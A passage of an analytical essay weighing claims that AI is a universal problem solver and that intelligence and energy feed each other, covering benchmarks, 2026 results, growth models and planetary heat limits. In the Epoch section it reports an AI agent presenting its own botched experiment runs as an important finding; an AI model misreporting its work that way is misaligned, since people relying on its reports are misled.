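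A more awkward difficulty is that the measure relies on the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter treated this as a minor matter, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. That is roughly right for predicting a sequence, but an agent that acts can lose far more. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a language that gives enormous weight to one environment, in which the reward drops to zero forever as soon as the agent departs from some arbitrary course of behaviour. AIXI then sticks to that behaviour and never finds out whether departing from it would really end the reward. By changing the language, Leike and Hutter could bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and the score of any program they chose arbitrarily close to the maximum. They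 concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

They chose those languages to cause problems, and an ordinary one may do much better. But nobody has found a principled way to decide which language is the natural one. Anyone running a practical test has to pick a language and sample programs from it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) does this with a very small programming language.

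Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is the best. In its economic critique, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. An agent that expects a simple world will do well if the world is simple, and the formula assumes that it is.

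### No free lunch

A group of theorems from the 1990s makes this dependence on assumptions precise. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) gives the original version, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search. Any two methods that look for good solutions by trying candidates one at a time, without repeats or prior knowledge of the problem, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems on the same set of candidates. This holds for any measure of performance.

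A small example shows why. Three plots of land lie in a row, and each is either wet or dry underground, so there are eight possible maps. Two prospectors can each drill two wells, and both start at plot 1. If Ann finds water there, she drills next door at plot 2. Otherwise, she skips to plot 3. Bob does the reverse.

| Plots 1, 2 and 3 | Ann's wells with water | Bob's wells with water |
|---|---|---|
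| dry, dry, dry | 0 | 0 |
| dry, dry, wet | 1 | 0 |
| dry, wet, dry | 0 | 1 |
| dry, wet, wet | 1 | 1 |
| wet, dry, dry | 1 | 1 |
| wet, dry, wet | 1 | 2 |
| wet, wet, dry | 2 | 1 |
| wet, wet, wet | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Over all eight maps, Ann finds no more water than Bob. She beats him on two maps and loses to him on two. Whatever plot 1 contains, plots 2 and 3 are each wet in half of the remaining maps, so the first well gives no information about the others and no cleverer rule would help. More generally, according to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a method "loses on as many" problems as it wins compared with blind guessing, when each win or loss is weighted by its size.

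Real groundwater usually lies in connected layers, though. If the two alternating maps, dry-wet-dry and wet-dry-wet, never occur, Ann strikes water seven times over the other six maps and Bob only five. Ann's rule is now better because it fits the geology.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the tie. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and the set must include every reshuffling of each problem's values. In the example, a map with two wet plots side by side must be as likely as one with two wet plots apart. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. Hutter goes further and calls the no-free-lunch result a "myth" with little practical importance, because hardly anyone wants to find the highest point of pure noise.

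Machine learning has its own version of the theorem, in which every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested how far real data depart from that average. Almost all possible datasets are incompressible noise, but programs much shorter than the data can reproduce most real ones. They also took tables of data on subjects such as online clicks and airline delays, rearranged them into the shape of images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables looked nothing like pictures, the networks learned patterns that also applied to new data. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random settings.

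One general learner can do well on many problems because the world has a lot of structure and the problems share some of it. This is the best theoretical support for Hassabis's plan, and the spread of a single neural network design across language, images and much else is evidence for it. But it supports a general problem solver only for problems with learnable structure, which excludes problems such as predicting the next draw of a fair lottery, where intelligence is no help.

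### What would count as a solution

Problems also differ in how people can tell when they have solved them. In 1973 Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, both at Berkeley, contrasted the problems of social planning with chess problems and equations. A mathematician can tell when an equation is solved, but a planner choosing the route of a motorway has no such clear point. Commuters want a shorter journey, residents want quiet, and shopkeepers on the old road want to keep their customers, so even describing the problem means favouring one group. The planner also can't try one route, measure the result and then undo it. Rittel and Webber called such problems "wicked", in the sense of tricky rather than evil, and wrote that their solutions are good or bad, not true or false.

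Some problems fall between the equation and the motorway because they have a definite answer, but someone has to do something in the physical world to find it. For example, thought alone cannot settle whether a molecule lowers blood pressure. Somebody has to make the molecule and give it to patients.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from extra intelligence and what else it needs. Economists ask the same question about labour. The extra output a factory gets from one more worker depends on what else the factory has, and an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

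He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. The outside world limits how fast work can go, since cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is. The necessary data may not exist, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, and even a vastly better mind could forecast them only a little further ahead. People impose constraints through laws, habits and fear, and physics imposes others, such as the speed of light. The supply of computing power and electricity is also a limit, but it relates to the separate claim that intelligence and energy increase each other.

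Amodei still thinks that intelligence will gradually overcome many of these limits, for example through experiments designed to give more information in less time, and that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. But he treats intelligence as one input among several, with a value that varies from task to task, which is a much more careful claim than that AI is a "universal problem solver".

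### Problems with answers that anyone can check

AI made its most spectacular progress in 2026 on problems of this sort. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month by Understanding AI, reports the result. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, and a 76,000-line version followed on 25 November.

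No human could read 17 million lines carefully enough to vouch for them, but with Lean nobody had to do that or trust Claude. The problem was also ideal, because Riemann had stated it precisely, generations of mathematicians had agreed that it mattered, and everyone knew what a solution would look like. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

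One proof, even a famous one, is little evidence of how reliable AI is across a field. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. In one problem, the agent had to redo a published calculation for a four-dimensional spacetime instead of a five-dimensional one, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Every problem had numerical answers that were hard to guess and easy to grade. Five AI agents each tried the whole set twice, once with web search and once without, and received no human hints.

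| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost about $116 for the whole set, or $2.33 a problem. The graders initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. The only problem that no agent solved was an inverse problem, which required finding an equation that would produce a given curve. Scores hardly changed without web search, even on problems that a person could not have started without the background paper, so the models must have memorised much of the literature.

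Each agent had only one attempt in each condition, so small gaps between the scores mean little. Some specialists had also used AI while preparing their solutions, which may have leaked a few answers. Neither point much weakens the main result that the best agents now calculate as well as world experts, over a far wider range than any one expert covers.

However, these were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, where someone already knew the technique and the agent had to extend it. They asked contributors to publish any important result instead of submitting it. They also point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question calculable. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when they get stuck, and tend to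 suggest new problems full of details that bore physicists. They say they cannot quantify this impression. If it is right, it would help explain why autonomous agents had solved major open problems in mathematics by October 2026 but had made no notable breakthrough in physics.

### Problems that need a laboratory

A protein that binds to a chosen target in the body can be the starting point for a drug. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised software for this. Laboratories then made proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs and found signs of binding for all five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's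 summary of a report by Nature's news team.

This is an impressive result for a model not built for biology, and it supports the idea of general intelligence that transfers from one field to another. But roughly eight in nine designs failed, and identifying them required laboratory testing because the model could not predict which ones would fail.

Whether 11 per cent is a good rate depends on how long each test takes and how much it costs. If every design had the same independent chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. That is excellent when a test takes a few days and costs little, but the same rate would be far too low if each test were a clinical trial lasting years. Binding is also only an early step, because a protein can bind to its target perfectly and still be toxic or do nothing for the patient.

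Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use medicine to set out a position between those of the AI industry and its most conservative critics. Some technologists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics answer that the slow part is testing drugs, not discovering them. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics on this but think the discussion should start there, with how to make trials faster, how far computer simulation can replace them, and which rules need to change. Narayanan and Kapoor argued for a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies.

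They link the overconfident view to Amodei's prediction of a compressed century. This is a little unfair, because his essay lists many bottlenecks. The real disagreement is about how quickly intelligence can get around those bottlenecks. The evidence from 2026 on this question is thin, because it includes many examples of faster design but few of faster trials.

Andreessen explains slow fields differently. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, an interview with Pethokoukis published soon after the manifesto, he contrasts televisions, which keep getting better and cheaper, with health care, education and housing, which keep getting more expensive. He says that progress has been rapid in the sectors where innovation "has been allowed to happen". He is partly right, because many delays in medicine come from rules that people could change. But if a lack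 of permission holds a field back, a more intelligent machine does not remove that obstacle. Someone still has to persuade legislators, regulators and patients, some of whom will have good reasons for supporting the rules.

### Open-ended work

Most jobs consist of neither proofs nor experiments. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing charts, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

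They stress that 65 per cent is a failure, because Epoch would have rejected any of this work or sent it back for revision. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's house style, while Epoch's designer drew a clean one. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

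Three weeks later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks, most of which consist of questions with checkable answers, may therefore be a poor guide to performance at real work. The models also tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work.

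Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They are testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and in the first round expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who writes about AI, used Fable 5.2 to produce original academic research that Mowshowitz considers interesting and useful. Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI", a general intelligence with very uneven abilities. One good result from an enthusiast shows that AI can do such work, but the reviewers' rejections mean it cannot yet do so dependably.

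### The record of failed limits

Accelerationists can reply that people have set limits like these for machines before, and have nearly always set them too low. Legg and Hutter observed in 2007 that memory and arithmetic had once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence but had become trivial for machines. The same paper illustrated a weakness of AI at the time with Deep Blue, which could not play if the rules of chess were changed. Few people would choose that example now. At Epoch itself, the researcher Anson Ho tried in February to get AI to do his own job, and it failed every task. By October the best models were earning two-thirds of the marks on a wider set of tasks, and Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch now partly automates that job. Given this record, AI's inability to do something in the autumn of 2026 is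 weak evidence that it will still be unable to do it in 2028.

The reply is strong against the claim that machines will never plan a good experiment or draw a clean chart. Competent judges agree fairly well about the quality of such work, even if they struggle to write down the rules, and developers can train abilities that people can recognise. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI to keep improving quickly.

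Intelligence can also turn a laboratory problem into one a computer can solve. Biologists needed months in a laboratory to work out the shape of a protein until DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict most shapes well enough from the sequence alone. If simulations ever became good enough, they could replace some drug trials in the same way. But somebody must first do enough experiments to show that the simulations are right. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory, and no comparable data exist for the effect of a new drug on a whole human body over ten years.

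We can infer much less about wicked problems from the record of failed limits, because no test result could count as solving one. Epoch can grade a chart because its staff know what they want from one. Somebody grading a plan for the motorway would first have to decide how many minutes of a commuter's time are worth a night of a resident's sleep, and anyone who disagreed with the weights would reject the grade. AI could still help a great deal by forecasting noise and traffic more accurately, or by finding a route that everyone prefers to the present one. Cheap enough tunnels might even end the dispute. Andreessen emphasises abundance because he hopes it can settle disputes in this way, since many are about who goes without.

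Other disputes would remain even in a world of abundance. In his interview with Pethokoukis, Andreessen complained that officials were grounding SpaceX's Starship rocket because they had decided it threatened a particular kind of bird. A better model could estimate how many birds each launch would kill, but Andreessen objected because he thought the rocket mattered more, not because he thought the officials had miscounted. Similarly, two people can agree on a forecast of AI's benefits and dangers and still disagree about how fast to develop it, because they differ on how much danger is worth accepting.

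## The feedback loop between intelligence and energy

An AI that could solve most problems would still be scarce if the chips and electricity to run it were scarce. Andreessen argues that intelligence and energy increase each other. Electricity powers the chips that run AI, and AI helps engineers improve algorithms, chips, power stations and grids. These improvements provide either more energy or more computation from the same amount of energy, so more AI can run and the loop repeats.

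Statisticians have measured the path from electricity to AI fairly well. They know much less about the path back.

### From electricity to AI

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts, roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. Consumption at data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50 per cent. The agency expects all data centres together to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. Total electricity demand is growing far more slowly. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the IEA estimates that it grew by 3 per cent in 2025 and forecasts growth of 3.6 per cent a year to 2030.

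The same amount of electricity also runs more AI each year. The IEA finds that better software and hardware have cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold annually. If people replaced every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume. Total consumption still rises because people keep finding uses that need more energy. Generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in Britain, where more efficient steam engines had led to more coal being burned.

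Chips account for part of this gain. Epoch AI research cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) found that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 each year. If the electricity used for AI multiplies by only 1.5 each year, each joule yields roughly twice as much computation as it did a year earlier. This figure is rough because the capacity estimate may include chips that don't yet have power. The efficiency gain also comes with much denser machines. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and its operators would have to remove as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce.

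### From AI back to energy

AI can add to the energy supply directly by making equipment work better. Operators already use it to spot failing transformers and to send more power through existing lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035, or about 3 per cent of the energy that final users consume worldwide. That is nearly four times what data centres will probably use in 2030.

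However, those savings are a forecast that assumes energy companies will overcome their lack of digital skills, scattered data and security worries. Reports of actual use are vaguer. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* describes Chinese state energy firms hurrying to adopt the AI model DeepSeek, and US government funding for AI that could help connect new projects to the grid, but it gives no measured gain in electricity from either. The IEA also expects that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which might cancel the savings.

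AI has affected energy more clearly through investment. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75 per cent in 2026. Five of them together now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and investors increasingly value turbine makers and some nuclear companies according to AI's prospects. This feedback from AI to energy can reverse if investors lose confidence in AI. It is also still small, since the IEA finds no sign in share prices that AI is benefiting the energy industry as a whole.

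More money can't quickly overcome shortages of the equipment data centres need. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of slides, the IEA lists the main bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, the process that joins chips and memory into one unit. It measures the delays in years. Some US developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. They also need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre demands, to cover breakdowns and swings in load, which requires more of the scarce turbines.

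Andreessen would blame much of this on a lack of permission, as he does in health care and housing. He points out that in 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, and claims that Americans could build them "anytime we decide we want to". AI might even speed up permits by drafting applications and checking designs. But even with every permit, a turbine maker still has to build a new factory, train its workers and test what they make. On this evidence, intelligence has so far done much less to increase the energy supply than energy has done to increase intelligence.

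### A model of the loop

Two equations can show how much this imbalance matters:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a\,E^{\alpha} I^{\beta} \qquad\qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = b\,I^{\gamma} E^{\delta}$$

- I is the amount of intelligence and E is the energy supply. The left-hand sides are the rates at which they grow.
- a and b set the overall speed.
- α is how much energy helps intelligence to grow. If α is 0.5, four times as much energy makes intelligence grow twice as fast.
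- γ is how much intelligence helps the energy supply to grow.
- β and δ are how much each one helps itself. Both are below 1, so on its own neither could keep up even a constant percentage growth rate.

For steady exponential growth, growth in intelligence and energy must each offset the other's diminishing returns. The percentage growth of intelligence stays constant only if α times the growth rate of energy equals (1 − β) times the growth rate of intelligence. The same condition for energy is that γ times the growth rate of intelligence equals (1 − δ) times the growth rate of energy. Multiplying the two conditions and cancelling the growth rates gives αγ = (1 − β)(1 − δ). If αγ is larger than this, growth keeps accelerating, and both quantities reach infinity at a finite date. If it is smaller, growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling.

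If β and δ are both 0.4, the threshold is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With α and γ at 0.5, αγ is 0.25, which is too low for a runaway. Raising γ to 0.8 brings αγ to 0.4, slightly above the threshold, and a runaway follows. The table shows the factor by which energy would increase if intelligence and energy both started out growing at 10 per cent a year. In the middle column, α and γ are both 0.6, which puts αγ exactly on the threshold.

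| Years | α = γ = 0.5 (below) | α = γ = 0.6 (equal) | α = 0.5, γ = 0.8 (above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 148 | about 460 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 22,026 | about 920,000 |
| 150 | 9,537 | 3.3 million | about 15 billion |

Even the loop that falls short of the threshold multiplies energy a thousandfold in a century, although its growth rate has halved by then. The runaway loop does not reach infinity until year 306. Starting from the roughly 20 terawatts the world uses now, it would pass the Sun's total output around year 180, so something would have to stop it more than a century before year 306. How fast a loop starts and which physical limit it meets first can therefore matter more than whether it crosses the threshold.

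Nobody has measured these four exponents, and intelligence has no agreed unit. The lack of a unit matters less than it seems, because measuring intelligence by the square of I would change β and γ but halve both sides of the threshold condition, so the loop would stay on the same side of it. A worse problem is that the model holds the exponents constant. If AI improved a thousandfold while turbine factories stayed the same, extra intelligence would probably help the energy supply less and less, and γ would fall.

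### Growth without new power stations

The model assumes that β is below 1, so intelligence cannot grow explosively without more energy. Much recent research on explosive growth questions that assumption, because AI can improve the algorithms that run on existing chips.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI research a given amount of computing power can do. Its growth is then

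$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}, \qquad r = 1 + \lambda - \varphi$$

where k sets the speed. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Twice as many researchers find less than twice as much, though, because they duplicate each other's work, and λ (at most 1) measures how much they do add. The number φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If λ is larger than φ, r exceeds 1 and efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date, even though nobody has added a chip or a power station.

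Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this idea to a network of research sectors that improve each other, and add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, they fully automate software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This condition matters a lot for energy, because the industry's delays come from physical work that AI has hardly begun to automate.

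Other economists put more weight on production. In most theories of growth, output depends on machines, workers and ideas. A richer economy can build more machines, but it does not automatically get more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could build those too. Doubling the machines and robots would then double output, better ideas would raise it further, and growth would keep accelerating. "Explosive" growth usually means roughly 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. In their survey of this research, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This favours Andreessen's version of the loop, because robots that built power stations and more robots would connect intelligence to energy much more tightly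 than software does.

Critics of the argument for explosive growth reply that an economy can grow no faster than its slowest essential part. Land and minerals are limited, governments may forbid some kinds of automation, and customers may still want a human nurse or priest. If such things make up an important share of what people want, cheap output elsewhere will raise total growth much less.

The software models also have a weakness. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that if only the total amount of research labour counts, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible, and so distinguishes efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. A million copies of a model that cannot choose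 a good experiment may be no better at choosing one than a single copy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power to run experiments and data to train on, so a shortage of either could slow software progress. The software loop would then still depend on chips and electricity, which it was supposed to do without.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines several of these factors in one ratio, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the ratio is below 1, the effect of each improvement fades from one cycle to the next, and when it is above 1, the effect grows until rising difficulty pushes the ratio back down. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the ratio can exceed 1 for the whole industry while staying below 1 in every company.

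### The time each cycle takes

Ord finds a problem that would remain even if r were well above 1. The equations treat growth as continuous, but in reality an AI system can help build the next one only once it is finished. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the length of this cycle, which he calls the "generation time", shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into the time available. The amount each cycle adds matters surprisingly little. Even a system that multiplied its abilities by a million every year would have only finite abilities after any number of years.

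Ord illustrates this with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. (The dates in Land's "Meltdown" converge on 2012 in the same way.) But if no doubling can take less than a month, the doubling time soon stops shrinking and speed merely doubles every month.

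Ord's theorem rules out infinity but not extremely rapid change. A quantity that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. Ord finds it quite plausible that the generation time would stop shrinking at some minimum while each cycle kept adding a fixed percentage. In that case, growth might speed up as machines took over the research, then settle into a steady exponential at machine speed, and finally level off.

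Generation times vary enormously. Ord estimates that engineers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that a better way of training a model takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Energy infrastructure is also slow to build. A new transmission line or turbine factory takes years, and no amount of intelligence will bring that close to zero. Andreessen's phrase "drive them both to infinity" is therefore false if he means it literally. It still works as a slogan for very fast growth, but the software part of the loop could repeat many times in the years it takes to build a power line.

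### How far AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the software loop comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code by May 2026 but could not yet design its own successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI R&D.

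When AI increases code output, research speeds up by a smaller factor. Readers of a post by Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, discussed why. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and choosing ideas and interpreting results take the rest. If AI makes coding ten times faster and nothing else changes, a 100-day project takes 55 days. Even with instant coding it would take 50, so the researcher could at most double their output. Anthropic's estimate in August fits this pattern. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

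METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

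METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, an effect slightly below a doubling and close to Anthropic's own estimate. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative.

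Google DeepMind's statements about how much AI contributes to its progress seem to conflict, but could both be true. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing abilities. If new ideas are getting harder to find, for example, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace.

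Together, these findings are good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence of how much. They do not establish runaway growth, because a one-time doubling of the growth rate still gives exponential growth, and Ord warns that even steadily rising growth rates need not lead to infinity. The evidence also gives little support to the energy half of Andreessen's loop. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so the extra speed came mainly from better use of the machines, not from a faster expansion of the power supply.

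### A thousand times the energy

Andreessen does set one measurable target, which is for everyone to use a thousand times as much energy as an American does now. Americans use an average of about 8.9 kilowatts each, counting all forms of energy, including petrol and the fuel burned in power stations. If all 8.2 billion people used that much, the total would be about 73 terawatts, nearly four times present world use. A thousand times that is 73,000 terawatts, or almost nine megawatts per person, about what a large offshore wind turbine produces in a strong wind.

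Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's brakes warm up as it stops, a wall absorbs the light from a lamp, and a chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat as it calculates. The Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so the target would release

$$\frac{73{,}000 \times 10^{12}\ \text{watts}}{510 \times 10^{12}\ \text{square metres}} \approx 143\ \text{watts per square metre}$$

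Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps only about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by around 3°C. The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so to radiate another 143 watts per square metre, the Earth would need an absolute temperature about 12 per cent higher, taking the surface average from 15°C to roughly 50°C. This estimate leaves out effects such as extra water vapour, which would make it hotter still.

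The target would still be unworkable under different assumptions. The figure for American energy use includes heat that power stations waste, and an all-electric country might maintain the same standard of living on half as much energy. That would still leave about 70 watts per square metre. Andreessen also hopes for a population of 50 billion. Without the saving from electrification, that would raise the total to about 870 watts per square metre, more than three times the heat that the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

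Clean energy doesn't solve the problem either, because using energy produces heat whether or not the source emits carbon. Nuclear fission and fusion, the two sources Andreessen recommends, release heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface. Solar panels add much less, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But the target equals about 42 per cent of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, before any losses from clouds, the atmosphere or the panels.

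These limits still leave room for people to use much more energy than they do today. Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre. Everyone could use about 28 times as much energy as the average American does now before this heat matched the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If all energy use grew by 3.6 per cent a year, the rate the IEA forecasts for electricity, the world would reach that point in about 130 years. For the next few decades, turbines and transmission lines will limit the energy supply far more than waste heat does. But the calculation does refute Andreessen's claim that there is no inherent conflict between unlimited growth and the natural environment, at least for growth on Earth.

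### The Kardashev scale and data centres in orbit

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev was considering how to detect radio signals from other civilisations, and sorted them by the power they might command. His Type I used about as much as humanity did at the time, around 4 terawatts. Type II used the whole output of its star, and Type III used that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula:

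$$K = \frac{\log_{10} P - 6}{10}$$

P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Each increase of 0.1 in K means ten times as much power. Sagan raised the threshold for Type I to 10,000 terawatts. By this formula, humanity is at about 0.73 and Andreessen's target is at about 1.09. Supporters of e/acc often describe climbing the scale as a goal, partly because of their views on thermodynamics.

A civilisation that wants to use much more energy than Type I has to leave the Earth, because the planet cannot shed the heat. The Sun gives out about 5 billion times as much power as Andreessen's target, and nearly all of it misses the planets. Computing is a natural industry to move first, since a data centre in space can send its results to Earth by radio or laser and radiate its heat into space.

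Several companies have started to try this. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with an Nvidia AI chip in November 2025. In the same month Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of satellites that would carry its AI chips in almost constant sunlight, with two prototypes due by early 2027. Google's researchers estimated that such satellites could compete with data centres on the ground if launch prices fell below about $200 a kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, and presented them as a first step towards a Type II civilisation.

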